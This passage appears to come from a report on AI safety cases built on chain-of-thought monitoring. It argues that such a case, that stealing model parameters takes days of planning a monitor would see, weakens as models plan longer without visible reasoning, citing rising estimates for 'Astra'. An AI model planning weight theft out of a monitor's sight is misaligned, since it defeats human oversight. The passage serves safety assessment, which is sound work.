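These changes also affect safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case based on chains of thought might claim that stealing a model's parameters takes days of skilled planning, that the model can't do that much planning without writing it down, and that a monitor would therefore see the plan. For Astra, the gap between half an hour and several days still supports this argument somewhat. But the developer has to measure direct ability again for every new model, preferably on tasks that resemble the harm in question. The UK institute's estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6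 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. Another increase by the same factor would bring it to more than four hours, and a second to about 38 hours.
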